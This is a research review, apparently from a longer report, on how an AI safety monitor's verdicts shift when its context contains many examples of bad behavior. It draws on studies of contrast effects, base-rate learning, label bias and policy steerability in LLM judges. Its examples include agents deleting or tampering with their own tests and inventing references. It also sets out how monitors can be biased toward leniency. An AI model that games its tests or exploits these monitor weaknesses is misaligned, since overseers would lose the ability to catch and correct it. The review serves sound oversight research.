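A monitor usually judges a batch without being told which verdicts were right, which resembles the condition without feedback. But its training may have included a lot of feedback, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments the effects of feedback lasted. After a block with feedback and few targets, people carried its stricter standard into the next block, and in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes this prevented the usual shift. The compensation account also requires earlier answers to balance against, which a model judging a batch has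 in its context but a monitor giving a single verdict on one long transcript does not.

None of this guarantees that a neural network will show contrast. A small network that Albrecht and Spektor trained on such sequences moved in the opposite direction from people.

### Identical documents after good and bad ones

The first evidence for language models came from work on search engines, where judges grade how well each document answers a query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, took ten queries, such as "how long is the life cycle of a flea", from a public test collection in which every document has a relevance grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). In each of 20 trials per query, they drew four or eight documents with grade 2 and put them at the end of each of two batches. One batch opened with irrelevant documents and the other with highly relevant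 ones. The model graded each batch in one response.

They call the effect they were looking for threshold priming, after a similar finding in human assessors. Averaging their results over the ten queries gives these grades for the final documents, which were the same in both batches:

| Model | 4 + 4 documents, after relevant ones | 4 + 4, after irrelevant ones | 8 + 8 documents, after relevant ones | 8 + 8, after irrelevant ones |
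|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

With four documents of each kind, every model graded the final documents higher after irrelevant documents than after relevant ones. For GPT-4 the gap was more than half a grade on a four-grade scale, and it grew in the longer batches. If the models graded an agent's conduct the same way, a mediocre act would get a better grade after eight terrible acts than after eight exemplary ones. A monitor that flagged everything below some grade would then flag the mediocre act less often after the terrible acts.

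LLaMa2-70B is the exception. In the longer batches, it gave slightly higher grades after relevant documents, though the difference was barely significant. The effect varied by query, with grades clearly higher after relevant documents for five queries, clearly lower for two, and about the same for three. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early grades may have acted as an anchor, pulling later grades toward them. So batch length can change the direction of the effect even within one model.

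The study has no neutral condition, which limits what it can show about laxness. All the final documents had a reference grade of 2. GPT-4 gave them an average of 2.06 after eight irrelevant documents and 1.29 after eight relevant ones. At least by the reference grades, the relevant documents apparently made GPT-4 too harsh, while the irrelevant ones left its grades about right. A monitor with the same bias would flag too many borderline acts among well-behaved agents and roughly the right number among badly behaved ones.

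These models are now several generations old. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 49 queries on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, and tried to reduce the effect by telling the model to imitate a personality. They compared each personality with the plain prompt in eight configurations that varied the batch length and the grade of the final documents. Telling the model to be highly open to experience reduced the effect in all eight configurations for Llama-3-70B and in seven for Llama-3-8B, but in only two for GPT-3.5. Telling it to be highly agreeable reduced the effect in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5.

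It is hard to conclude much from this, because the researchers counted any reduction in the average gap, however small, and with ten personalities some would reduce it by luck. They also measured the gap's size but not its direction, so the results don't show whether the newer models' grades shift toward their context or away from it. They didn't measure accuracy either, so a useless model that gave every document the same grade would have no gap.

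### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, provide more recent evidence and a much more precise model. They put 30 research proposals in a single prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accept or reject every proposal in turn. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the order each time, and collected 6,000 verdicts from each AI model.

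Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after one it had rejected and 66.6% of those that came right after one it had accepted, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Part of this gap would arise without any bias, because each proposal appears only once per batch, so the proposals remaining after an accepted one are slightly worse on average. In a batch of 30, this can produce a gap of up to 1/29, or about 3.4 points, if the model's verdict on each proposal never varies.

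The statistical model that Li and Ding fitted avoids this problem by estimating the quality of every proposal separately:

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γ + u

Here θ is the quality of the proposal being judged. Y₁ is 1 if the model accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, and Y₂ and Y₃ code the two verdicts before that in the same way. γ applies only to the first proposal in a batch, and u is a random amount that makes some batches more lenient than others. Y₁ alone was enough to describe Gemini's verdicts, while describing those of the other two models required all three earlier verdicts.

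β₁ was negative for all three, so an acceptance made another acceptance less likely. For Gemini it was −0.529. A proposal with an even chance after a rejection would therefore have a 37% chance after an acceptance. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more strongly, with coefficients of −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. A proposal with an even chance after three rejections would have a 26% chance if the most recent verdict were an acceptance, and 15% if all three were.

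For a monitor, rejecting an item corresponds to flagging it. A monitor with Claude Haiku's coefficients would flag the same borderline act 85% of the time after passing three items in a row, but only 50% of the time after flagging three in a row. The fitted model includes only the previous three decisions, so flagging thirty items in a row would have no more effect than flagging three.

Applying this result to a mostly bad context assumes that it still holds when the overall mix changes. Every batch held the same 30 proposals, so the coefficients describe short runs of good and bad verdicts within a fixed mix. Li and Ding's model correctly predicted 34 of 36 statistics about how verdicts follow one another in 100 new batches, but those batches held the same proposals too. If 27 of the 30 proposals in a prompt were terrible, a judge might react to the whole batch in a way that the last three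 verdicts don't capture.

The equation also leaves out the content of the earlier proposals. A negative β₁ could reflect contrast, where a weak proposal makes the next one look stronger. It could also mean that the model avoids giving the same verdict too many times in a row, whatever the proposals contain, much as Lyu and colleagues think people balance their answers. Rejected proposals are mostly the weak ones, so the two explanations are hard to separate here. Either way, the monitor would flag less after a run of flags. But if it was only balancing its verdicts, a transcript full of bad behavior with no verdicts in it would not make it flag less.

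Serial contrast may help explain why batching moved some verdicts up and others down in Xie and Alanwar's harm task. In a shuffled batch, some items follow bad neighbors and others follow good ones, so contrast would shift verdicts in both directions, and the shifts would mostly cancel in the total. When nearly all the neighbors are bad, most shifts would go in the same direction and cancel much less.

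The γ term matters when comparing a monitor's verdict on a lone item with its verdict on the same item in a batch. For Claude Haiku, it was +1.879. In a simulated batch of six equally good proposals, this judge would accept the first 91% of the time and the second only 42%. A lone item is always first, so the comparison would mix the effect of bad neighbors with the effect of having any neighbors. A later section covers the balanced orderings and model-based corrections that Li and Ding show can handle some of these biases.

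### Grading quality and applying a rule

In both model experiments, the judge graded quality, which is partly relative. A committee that can fund only a few proposals should compare them, and a search engine has to put some document first. Levari and colleagues similarly note that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Most of a monitor's decisions are like the police officer's, because it applies a written rule.

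There is little evidence on how much a rule protects a judge from contrast effects. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who decide the factual question of whether two prints match. Without feedback, the examiners showed no shift when the share of matches changed. That is encouraging for monitors that check facts, although it is a single study of people.

However, the search engine prompt in the 2024 study did contain a rule of sorts, a one-sentence definition of each of the four grades, and the grades still moved by more than half a point. The definitions left room for interpretation, because a judge had to decide whether a passage held "the exact answer" or only some answer. Many monitoring policies are no more precise.

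A monitor can also get the facts right but judge their seriousness relative to other acts in its context. Suppose one agent deletes the tests it can't pass and the next skips one test. The monitor may describe both acts correctly but rate the skipped test as minor because it has just seen the deletions. If only acts above a certain severity are flagged, the second agent won't be flagged.

Monitoring also differs from these tasks because earlier misconduct in a single agent's transcript is evidence about its later steps. A suspicious act may therefore deserve a flag even if it looks mild next to the others, whereas contrast would make a monitor less likely to flag it. In the other tasks, people can't infer the color of one dot from the last, beyond what they know of the overall mix, or judge a research proposal by the weakness of an unrelated one.

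## Why a monitor might flag more when bad behavior is common

The case that a monitor surrounded by bad behavior will flag more is as good as the case from masking and contrast that it will flag less. If the monitor learns from its context that misbehavior is common, it needs less evidence to flag the next item. Language models may also flag more simply because they tend to repeat the answers they find in their context.

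### The best criterion at a given base rate

Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, and the aim is to make as few errors as possible. The monitor should then flag an item whenever it is more likely to be bad than good. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the item is bad = [p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

Here p is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how much more often bad items produce this evidence than good items do. If x is the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, good items have mean −d'/2 and bad items have mean d'/2. With a standard deviation of 1 for both, the likelihood ratio is

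exp[−(x − d'/2)² / 2] / exp[−(x + d'/2)² / 2] = exp(d'x)

The odds reach 1 when d'x = ln[(1 − p) / p], so the best criterion is

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

For a monitor with d' = 2, this gives:

| Base rate | c* | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors per 100 items at c* | Errors per 100 items at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 2% | 7 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 16 |
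| 90% | −1.1 | 98% | 54% | 7 | 16 |

When bad items are rare, the best monitor misses more than half of them, because a lower cutoff would add more false alarms than hits. When 90% of items are bad, the best monitor flags more than half of the good ones. So a monitor that gives the same item different verdicts in different contexts may be making fewer errors than one with a fixed cutoff.

If misses and false alarms are not equally bad, the criterion starts at a different point but still moves the same distance as the base rate rises. For example, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, c* falls from −0.05 at a base rate of 10% to −2.25 at 90%, a drop of 2.2, as in the table.

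How well the monitor can tell bad items from good ones matters more. With d' = 4, which might describe fairly blatant misbehavior, the best monitor's hit rate rises only from 93% to 99% as bad items go from rare to common, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 7%. With d' = 1, the best monitor flags under 5% of bad items when bad items are rare and over 95% of good items when good items are rare, because it has so little evidence about each item that its flags mostly follow the base rate.

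Minimizing total errors isn't always the right aim, though. If most agents misbehave and someone wants to find the few honest ones, a monitor that flags half of the honest agents is of little use.

### Learning the base rate from the context

A monitor usually has to estimate the base rate from what it reads. The standard method starts with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b), as if the monitor had already seen a + b items, of which a were bad. Each new bad item adds 1 to a, and each new good item adds 1 to b.

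Suppose a monitor's prior for the share of bad items is Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2%. After it reads 20 items, 18 of them bad, its estimate rises to 19/70, or 27%. The next item contains evidence that is three times as common among bad items as among good ones. The chance that this item is bad would have been 6% before the monitor read the 20 items, but it is now 53%, so the monitor should flag it, even though the evidence in the item is no stronger.

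The first few bad items have the largest effect. Going from zero to two bad items in twenty raises the log-odds of the base rate by 1.1, while going from ten to eighteen raises them by only 0.7. Masking also has most of its effect at low rates of contamination, so the two explanations would be distinguished by whether flagging rises or falls, not by the shape of the curve.

The firmer the monitor's starting estimate, the less it should learn from new items. Beta(20, 980) also has a mean of 2%, but it is equivalent to having already seen a thousand items. After the same 20 items, its mean rises only to 3.7%, and the doubtful item has a 10% chance of being bad.

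Within one agent's transcript, it makes sense for the monitor to start with an estimate that shifts easily with new evidence. In a batch of transcripts from unrelated agents, the earlier items are weaker evidence about the next one. If an engineer picked the earlier items because they were bad, their number is no evidence about the next item from ordinary traffic, and the monitor shouldn't adjust its estimate at all.

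### Expecting bad behavior and excusing it

Bad behavior in the context can change how often a monitor expects misbehavior and what it counts as misbehavior. Only the second change is normalization. Suppose a monitor has read many invented references, and an agent then cites a source the monitor can't look up. The monitor might reasonably conclude that this reference is probably invented too, which would lower its criterion for flagging. It might also conclude that inventing references is acceptable in this setting, which would raise the criterion.

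The base rate is only useful when the facts are in doubt. If a transcript shows an agent deleting tests against its instructions, the monitor doesn't need the base rate to tell what happened. The base rate also doesn't help it decide whether skipping one test is serious enough to flag, but contrast would affect that judgment. In the same bad transcript, a monitor might therefore flag more doubtful references because of the base rate and fewer skipped tests because of contrast. An experiment that pooled these two kinds of item could find no change because the effects cancel out.

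### Do language models use base rates?

There is some evidence that language models do something like this calculation. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had models predict flips of a biased coin after reading earlier flips. The models broadly followed Bayesian updating, and their errors came mainly from poor starting estimates. The earlier flips also affected their predictions more than explicit statements about the coin's bias did. If the same holds for monitors, telling a monitor that misbehavior is rare may have little effect when its context is full of misbehavior.

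*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later found larger errors. It gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 flips each and compared their predictions with the Beta calculation. The predictions moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. A monitor that went too far would treat a bad context as stronger evidence than it is and flag too many good items.

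Stating the base rate directly gives a cleaner measurement. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds for every text by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

Base models, which have had no training as assistants, shifted less than this, and most models trained as assistants shifted more. The statement moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons and left sensitivity roughly unchanged, as signal detection theory predicts.

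The overreaction matters because most deployed monitors have had assistant training. But a number in the instructions is easier for a model to use than a rate it has to work out from transcripts. The models were also small (4 to 12 billion parameters) and poor at the task, with many d' values near or below zero.

Laubrock's study also points to a benefit of labeled examples that is unrelated to the base rate. With 16 labeled examples, half human and half AI, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages. Similarly, a monitor that has seen several labeled examples of an agent's trick may recognize the next one more easily, and so catch more bad items without flagging more good ones.

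### Copying the most common answer

A model can also flag more without estimating anything. Language models can pick up a task from a few labeled examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and the mix of labels affects their answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 gave a label too often when it was more common among the examples, which they called majority-label bias. In a fact-completion task with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an example answer, although only 24.7% of the correct answers were repeats.

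They also found a recency bias toward labels near the end of the prompt, which could outweigh the majority label. When the first three of four film reviews were labeled positive and the last was labeled negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half of them were.

These biases mostly shifted the criterion. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but raising the cutoff for "positive" from a probability of 50% to 68% brought its accuracy to 94%. The model could tell the reviews apart but leaned toward one answer, a bias called a label prior. Zhao and colleagues measured it by replacing the review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, the model rated "N/A" 62% likely to be positive. A later section covers the calibration methods that grew out of this.

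In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier parts of its input. They gave two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, examples with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". When they disabled about 1% of the attention heads, the units that do this weighing, average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4%.

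In their account, these heads compare the new item with each labeled example and pass on that example's label in proportion to the similarity. The weights for examples with the same label add up. If a new item resembled four earlier items equally and three of them were labeled "bad", that label would get three quarters of the weight. Later examples also get more weight because of their position. Removing the position term from these heads made accuracy vary less with the order of the examples, but only by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J, so recency bias must arise partly elsewhere.

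If this account is right, a monitor should be most biased toward the label "bad" on items that resemble the earlier bad ones. That would help it catch a repeated exploit but also cause false alarms on honest work that looks similar.

### Label effects in newer models

Majority-label bias persists in recent models. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read both images and text on two medical tasks, detecting malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs. The models diagnosed the condition more often as the share of positive examples in the prompt rose, and the relationship was mostly linear. But in a sentiment task with four examples in the prompt, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found smaller majority effects in larger and instruction-tuned models.

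*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which six base models were given eight examples that all had the same label. In the main task, a model read a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and had to answer "dog" or "cat". After eight "cat" labels, accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12% in every model, compared with 51 to 86% after balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. Adding one "dog" example just before the question completely undid the effect, but adding it at the start of the prompt made no difference.

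Liu argues this is not Bayesian learning. When the examples were labeled with various nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on "dog", although nonsense labels give no reason to doubt that a barking animal is a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers represented the correct answer almost perfectly even after eight "cat" labels, but later layers overrode it. A monitor with this fault would still distinguish good behavior from bad internally but give every case the same verdict.

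These were small base models without chat formatting, unlike most monitors. Chat formatting reduced the gap between uniform and balanced labels to 18 percentage points in an instruction-tuned Llama model and reversed it in a Qwen model.

The nearest test to a monitor uses a judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos, after four labeled examples. The answers were identical in every condition, and two people had labeled 200 of them for each of two sets of questions, with another model settling disagreements. Treating a rejection as a flag, the error counts for the first set give these measures:

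| Labels of the four examples | Flagged, of answers people rejected | Flagged, of answers people accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reject, 1 accept | 62% | 27% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 of each | 54% | 37% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 of each, other examples | 62% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 reject, 3 accept | 24% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Mostly "accept" labels raised the criterion by about one standard deviation, but mostly "reject" labels didn't lower it. The second set of questions gave the same pattern. So although a context full of verdicts of no misbehavior made the monitor more lenient, a context full of verdicts of misbehavior might not make it any stricter.

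Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward accepting, so "reject" labels first have to offset this. The counts don't clearly support this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about 55% of answers in the first set, slightly fewer than people did. The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from one set of examples for each imbalance, and the mostly "accept" set had a different mix of question types. A more extreme imbalance toward "reject" might still have an effect.

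In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that the more surprising a label was, the further it shifted the model's label prior toward that label. They tested this by adding single examples to a fixed prompt on four binary classification tasks, and measured surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the label beforehand. If monitors work the same way, a "bad" verdict on an innocent-looking item would increase later flagging more than a "bad" verdict on a blatant item.

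They also found an anti-recency bias, in which the model tended to avoid the latest label. The bias faded as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20. Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite bias in GPT-3, but Li and Ding's models also tended to avoid repeating their last verdict. The evidence for copying is therefore strongest for examples that someone else has labeled. A model's own verdicts may work differently, and a later section covers Temkit's experiment on them.

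### A small network that favored the majority

Albrecht and Spektor argue that we should expect any system trained to minimize errors to favor the common category. They trained a recurrent network, which reads items in order and keeps a short memory of them, on 500 items split evenly between two categories and 500 split 90/10. On a test also split 90/10, it recognized 100% of items in the common category but only 61% in the rare one. People instead shift toward the rare category.

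Label noise could explain most of the gap, although the gap looks like a lowered threshold for the common answer. The network had to classify numbers between 0 and 1, and the labels near the midpoint were partly random. About 10% of the test numbers came from the upper half, but 161 of 999 had the rare label, which is close to what this noise would produce. The reported scores imply that the network assigned the rare label about 99 times. A cutoff fixed at the midpoint would have assigned it about 100 times, and would also have correctly labeled only about 60% of the numbers that had the rare label.

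The general argument about minimizing errors follows from the formula for c*, so it doesn't depend on this simulation. But the simulation is weak evidence that the network's standard moved.

### When the context doesn't mark bad behavior as bad

Both reasons for flagging more require some sign that the earlier items were bad, such as a verdict, a user's complaint, or an agent's admission that it cheated. A long transcript may contain no such sign, so the monitor may have to recognize the bad steps by itself.

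Return to the monitor that starts with an estimate of 2% and reads 18 bad items among 20. If the misbehavior is subtle and it recognizes only eight of them, it counts the other ten as good:

| How the context presents the 18 bad items | Estimated base rate | Chance that the doubtful item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 2% | 6% |
| Marked as bad | 27% | 53% |
| Unmarked, and the monitor recognizes eight | 13% | 31% |
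| Marked as acceptable, and the monitor believes it | 1.4% | 4% |

When the bad behavior in its context is unmarked, the monitor has no labels to copy. It should still become more suspicious, but in this example not enough to flag the item. Words alone may have some effect. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J gave the label "hate" a probability of 95% when its input was a string of random words from a hate-speech dataset. Random English words didn't have this effect. A transcript full of words like "bypass" and "conceal" might similarly push a monitor toward "misbehavior". But the random words in that experiment replaced the item being judged, so it doesn't show that words in the surrounding context have the same effect.

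If the context labels the bad behavior acceptable, both reasons predict fewer flags. The estimated base rate changes little, because the monitor already expected little misbehavior. The labels could reduce flags much more, as they did in the study by Ahmad and colleagues, where the judge flagged only 24% of the answers that people had rejected. The labels could also teach the monitor that these acts are allowed, which would be normalization.

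In a batch or a running conversation, the monitor writes the labels itself, so early mistakes can affect later verdicts. If it misses the first few bad items, its context fills with bad items labeled good. If it raises false alarms and then treats them as facts, it overestimates the base rate. Suppose the monitor with the 2% starting estimate reads 100 good items and wrongly flags 16 of them. If it counted those flags as bad items, it would estimate a base rate of 11% in a stream that contains no misbehavior, which would lead it to flag still more.

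## Why a monitor might not move at all: standards fixed in training

Masking, contrast and a learned base rate matter only if context affects the monitor's verdicts, and it may have very little effect. Developers train most language models on many examples of harmful and harmless content, and a model still applies the standard it learned from them when it works as a monitor. If that standard is firm enough, the monitor will flag an agent for deleting its tests even if the previous forty agents did the same.

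### Explaining unfamiliar terms to a judge

The fullest evidence for this view comes from *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, by Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026). They tested 13 judges. Ten were general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were guards, which are models trained specially to screen text for harm. In the main experiments, each judge read one user request and a safety policy, then answered "unsafe" or "safe" without an explanation. The policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. Neutral information counted as safe on every topic except child sexual abuse.

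A judge has to work out what a request means and then apply the policy to it. Alloula and colleagues defined a measure for each step:

context-sensitivity = share of verdicts that change when the experimenter adds information about the request

steerability = share of verdicts that change when the experimenter changes the safety policy

A flip can be right or wrong, so they also measured accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate.

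Two sets of requests tested context-sensitivity. NovelPrompts has 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ended. The writers tried to make each request impossible to judge without knowing the new term. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge.

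On NovelPrompts, a short explanation of the term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, a gain of about 10%. On MultilingualPrompts, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms. When the researchers paired each request with an explanation written for a different request, F1 hardly changed on either set.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. The judges that changed the most verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change the most after an irrelevant one, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard changed the most in every comparison. So irrelevant context did affect some verdicts, without making the judges noticeably worse overall.

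### Changing the policy

When Alloula and colleagues removed the safety policy, the judges' accuracy changed by no more than about 0.02. The judges apparently already had a standard much like the one in the policy. The researchers then wrote two policies that conflicted with that standard. Under one, everything about self-harm was safe and everything about sex was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a listed topic was unsafe, even a question about where to find help. These policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on MultilingualPrompts, but they changed only about 5%.

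The judges could follow an odd policy if it had nothing to do with their training. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most of them correctly classified over 95% of texts on sports and other subjects. Harmful requests, which this policy counted as safe, were harder to classify. Cohere's small Tiny Aya and the Claude models got 15 to 45% of them wrong.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to be part of the cause. When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced these labels with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts between the two conflicting policies. The new labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the other two, where the judges also read a model's response to each request, accuracy under the stricter policy fell from 68% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

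*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether a monitor's verdict depends on the rule that was broken. The researchers took unsafe cases and deleted only the violated rules from the policy, which made the correct verdict "safe". The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the same model with reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow custom policies. The verdicts that stayed "unsafe" could reflect a trained standard overriding the policy, but the remaining rules must have prompted many of them. When the researchers deleted every rule, the models called almost everything safe, whereas a trained standard alone would have kept producing flags.

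Training can also remove much of the rigidity. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired images with policies that permit them and policies that block them, and scored models from 0 to 100 on whether their verdicts changed correctly. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 4.8, but a guard of the same size and model family scored 72.1 after training that included matched pairs of policies for the same image. *SingGuard* (2026) trains a guard in a similar way, because putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will apply it. Such training may have a drawback, since Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information.

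### Where the prior is weak

Alloula and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation of their results, in which context changes a verdict when the judge's prior is weak, meaning the judge was unsure before reading the context. The odds from the previous section show why. Suppose a monitor flags any act it rates as more than 50% likely to be a violation, and a context full of bad behavior either divides the odds of a violation by 5, as contrast might, or multiplies them by 5, as a higher base rate might.

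| Chance of a violation before the context | After dividing the odds by 5 | After multiplying the odds by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 44% | 95% |
| 60% | 23% | 88% |
| 30% | 8% | 68% |
| 5% | 1% | 21% |

The monitor flags the act in the top row and passes the one in the bottom row regardless of context, but context reverses its verdict on some of the acts in between. The account therefore predicts which verdicts will change, but not in which direction.

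The evidence that training fixes a monitor's standards is indirect. Verdicts changed about twice as often on NovelPrompts as on MultilingualPrompts, and within each set they changed more often on requests with rarer words. Alloula and colleagues measured rarity by how often a request's rarest word appears in a large sample of web text, which is only a rough guide to what a judge knows. For example, "LeBron" is a common name, but an explanation of its new use as sexual slang changed 38% of verdicts on one request.

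*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, supports the account in a different setting. It tested nine frontier models on items chosen because judges were likely to be uncertain about them, and the models changed 25 to 71% of their verdicts when testers disputed them with scripted objections. Among the predictors that took little compute, the best indicator of which verdicts would change was how much the models had agreed with one another beforehand.

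### A stress test with nearly the opposite result

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that judges changed many verdicts when the policy changed. The judges were four small, cheap models that read transcripts of AI agents along with a policy covering offenses such as fraud and sharing user data without permission. A reliable judge should pass three tests. Its verdicts should stay the same when a policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, they should become more lenient when the policy does, and any unstable verdicts should be mostly on ambiguous cases.

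For the first test, three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved six features of the policy, including its exceptions and what to do in uncertain cases. Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the judge reads the same prompt again

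The table gives this rate for the rewording that moved exceptions to the front of the policy. The other columns give the share of verdicts that changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, for 200 transcripts per judge. "Clear" means people gave a transcript the same label under both a strict and a lenient standard.

| Judge | Strict to lenient, all transcripts | Clear transcripts | Ambiguous transcripts | Exceptions moved, excess flips |
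|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 6.6% |

All but one of the 398 changes under the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe, so the policy clearly affected the judges' verdicts. But moving the exceptions also changed 6 to 9% of verdicts for three of the judges, and the result for GPT-5.4-mini could be chance. In one case, an agent republished a public-health article, and people labeled this safe under both standards. DeepSeek labeled it safe three times in a row, then unsafe when synonyms replaced some of the policy's words.

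Rewordings that kept the same meaning caused no excess flips in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but switching to a lenient policy still changed 59% of its verdicts. Weng and colleagues found similarly large shifts when they switched from strict to lenient on another set of transcripts and with a second policy.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies changed their policies in different ways. Weng and colleagues kept the same six categories in both policies, but instructed the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict one and to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases under the lenient one. A judge can follow either instruction by changing its criterion for answering "unsafe", without changing its view of what is harmful. Alloula and colleagues' policies contradicted the judges' view of what is harmful, for example by defining self-harm content as safe. Their stricter policy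 did lower a threshold, but it required the judges to flag plainly innocent questions, to which a "when in doubt" instruction would not apply.

The flip rates also need to be compared with different baselines. In Alloula and colleagues' experiment, 5% of verdicts changed when over 15% should have, so the judges made at most a third of the required changes. Some of those changes may have been noise, because the four small judges in the stress test changed between 0.7 and 6.8% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again.

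Weng and colleagues didn't establish how many verdicts should have changed, but their human labels offer a rough guide. The reported rates imply that people changed their labels on only 50 of the 200 transcripts, or 25%, while the judges changed between 32 and 71% of their verdicts. The comparison isn't exact because people used differently worded standards, but these judges seem to have reacted too much to the policy, while Alloula and colleagues' judges reacted too little.

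The kind of material being judged probably matters too. Safety training covers requests about hate or self-harm heavily, so judges should have strong priors about them. They may have weaker priors about whether a user authorized an agent to send a file to a particular person. If so, the weak-prior account could explain part of the difference between the studies.

No model was tested in both main experiments, but the two studies found similar differences between model families. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable of Alloula and colleagues' judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, and in the stress test GPT-5.4-mini changed nearly twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku 4.5. The answer format also differed, because Weng and colleagues asked for a short rationale with each verdict. Testing both kinds of policy change on the same judges and cases would show how much each of these differences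 matters.

### What a fixed standard predicts when most behavior is bad

If monitors have firm standards for some acts and weak ones for others, they should keep flagging flagrant misbehavior however common it becomes, while their verdicts on borderline or unfamiliar acts drift. Xie and Alanwar's results fit this prediction. Reshuffling the other items in a batch changed far more decisions on the ambiguous tasks than on the easy one. The next section covers an experiment that compares clear and uncertain items directly, and another in which verifiers didn't respond to framing.

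An act has to be flagrant to the model, though, not just to a person. An engineer may see at once that an agent has tampered with its own tests, but a model whose safety training concentrated on hate speech and self-harm may be less sure. Internal tools and company rules pose the same problem as slang from after the training cutoff. In the stress test, Claude Haiku changed its verdict on clear transcripts almost as often as on ambiguous ones, which is a further warning. But a clear transcript there isn't necessarily flagrant, since the category includes minor violations that both standards prohibit and behavior that both allow.

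A fixed standard can also be wrong. If a company forbids something that safety training treats as harmless, a rigid monitor may miss it whether it is rare or common. That monitor would get a perfect score in an experiment that only measured changes between contexts.

Neither study varied how many bad items surrounded the one being judged. Each prompt contained a single case, and the irrelevant context was an explanation of a term unrelated to the request, which is probably easy to ignore. Twenty transcripts of the same kind as the one being judged, perhaps with verdicts attached, would be much harder to ignore.

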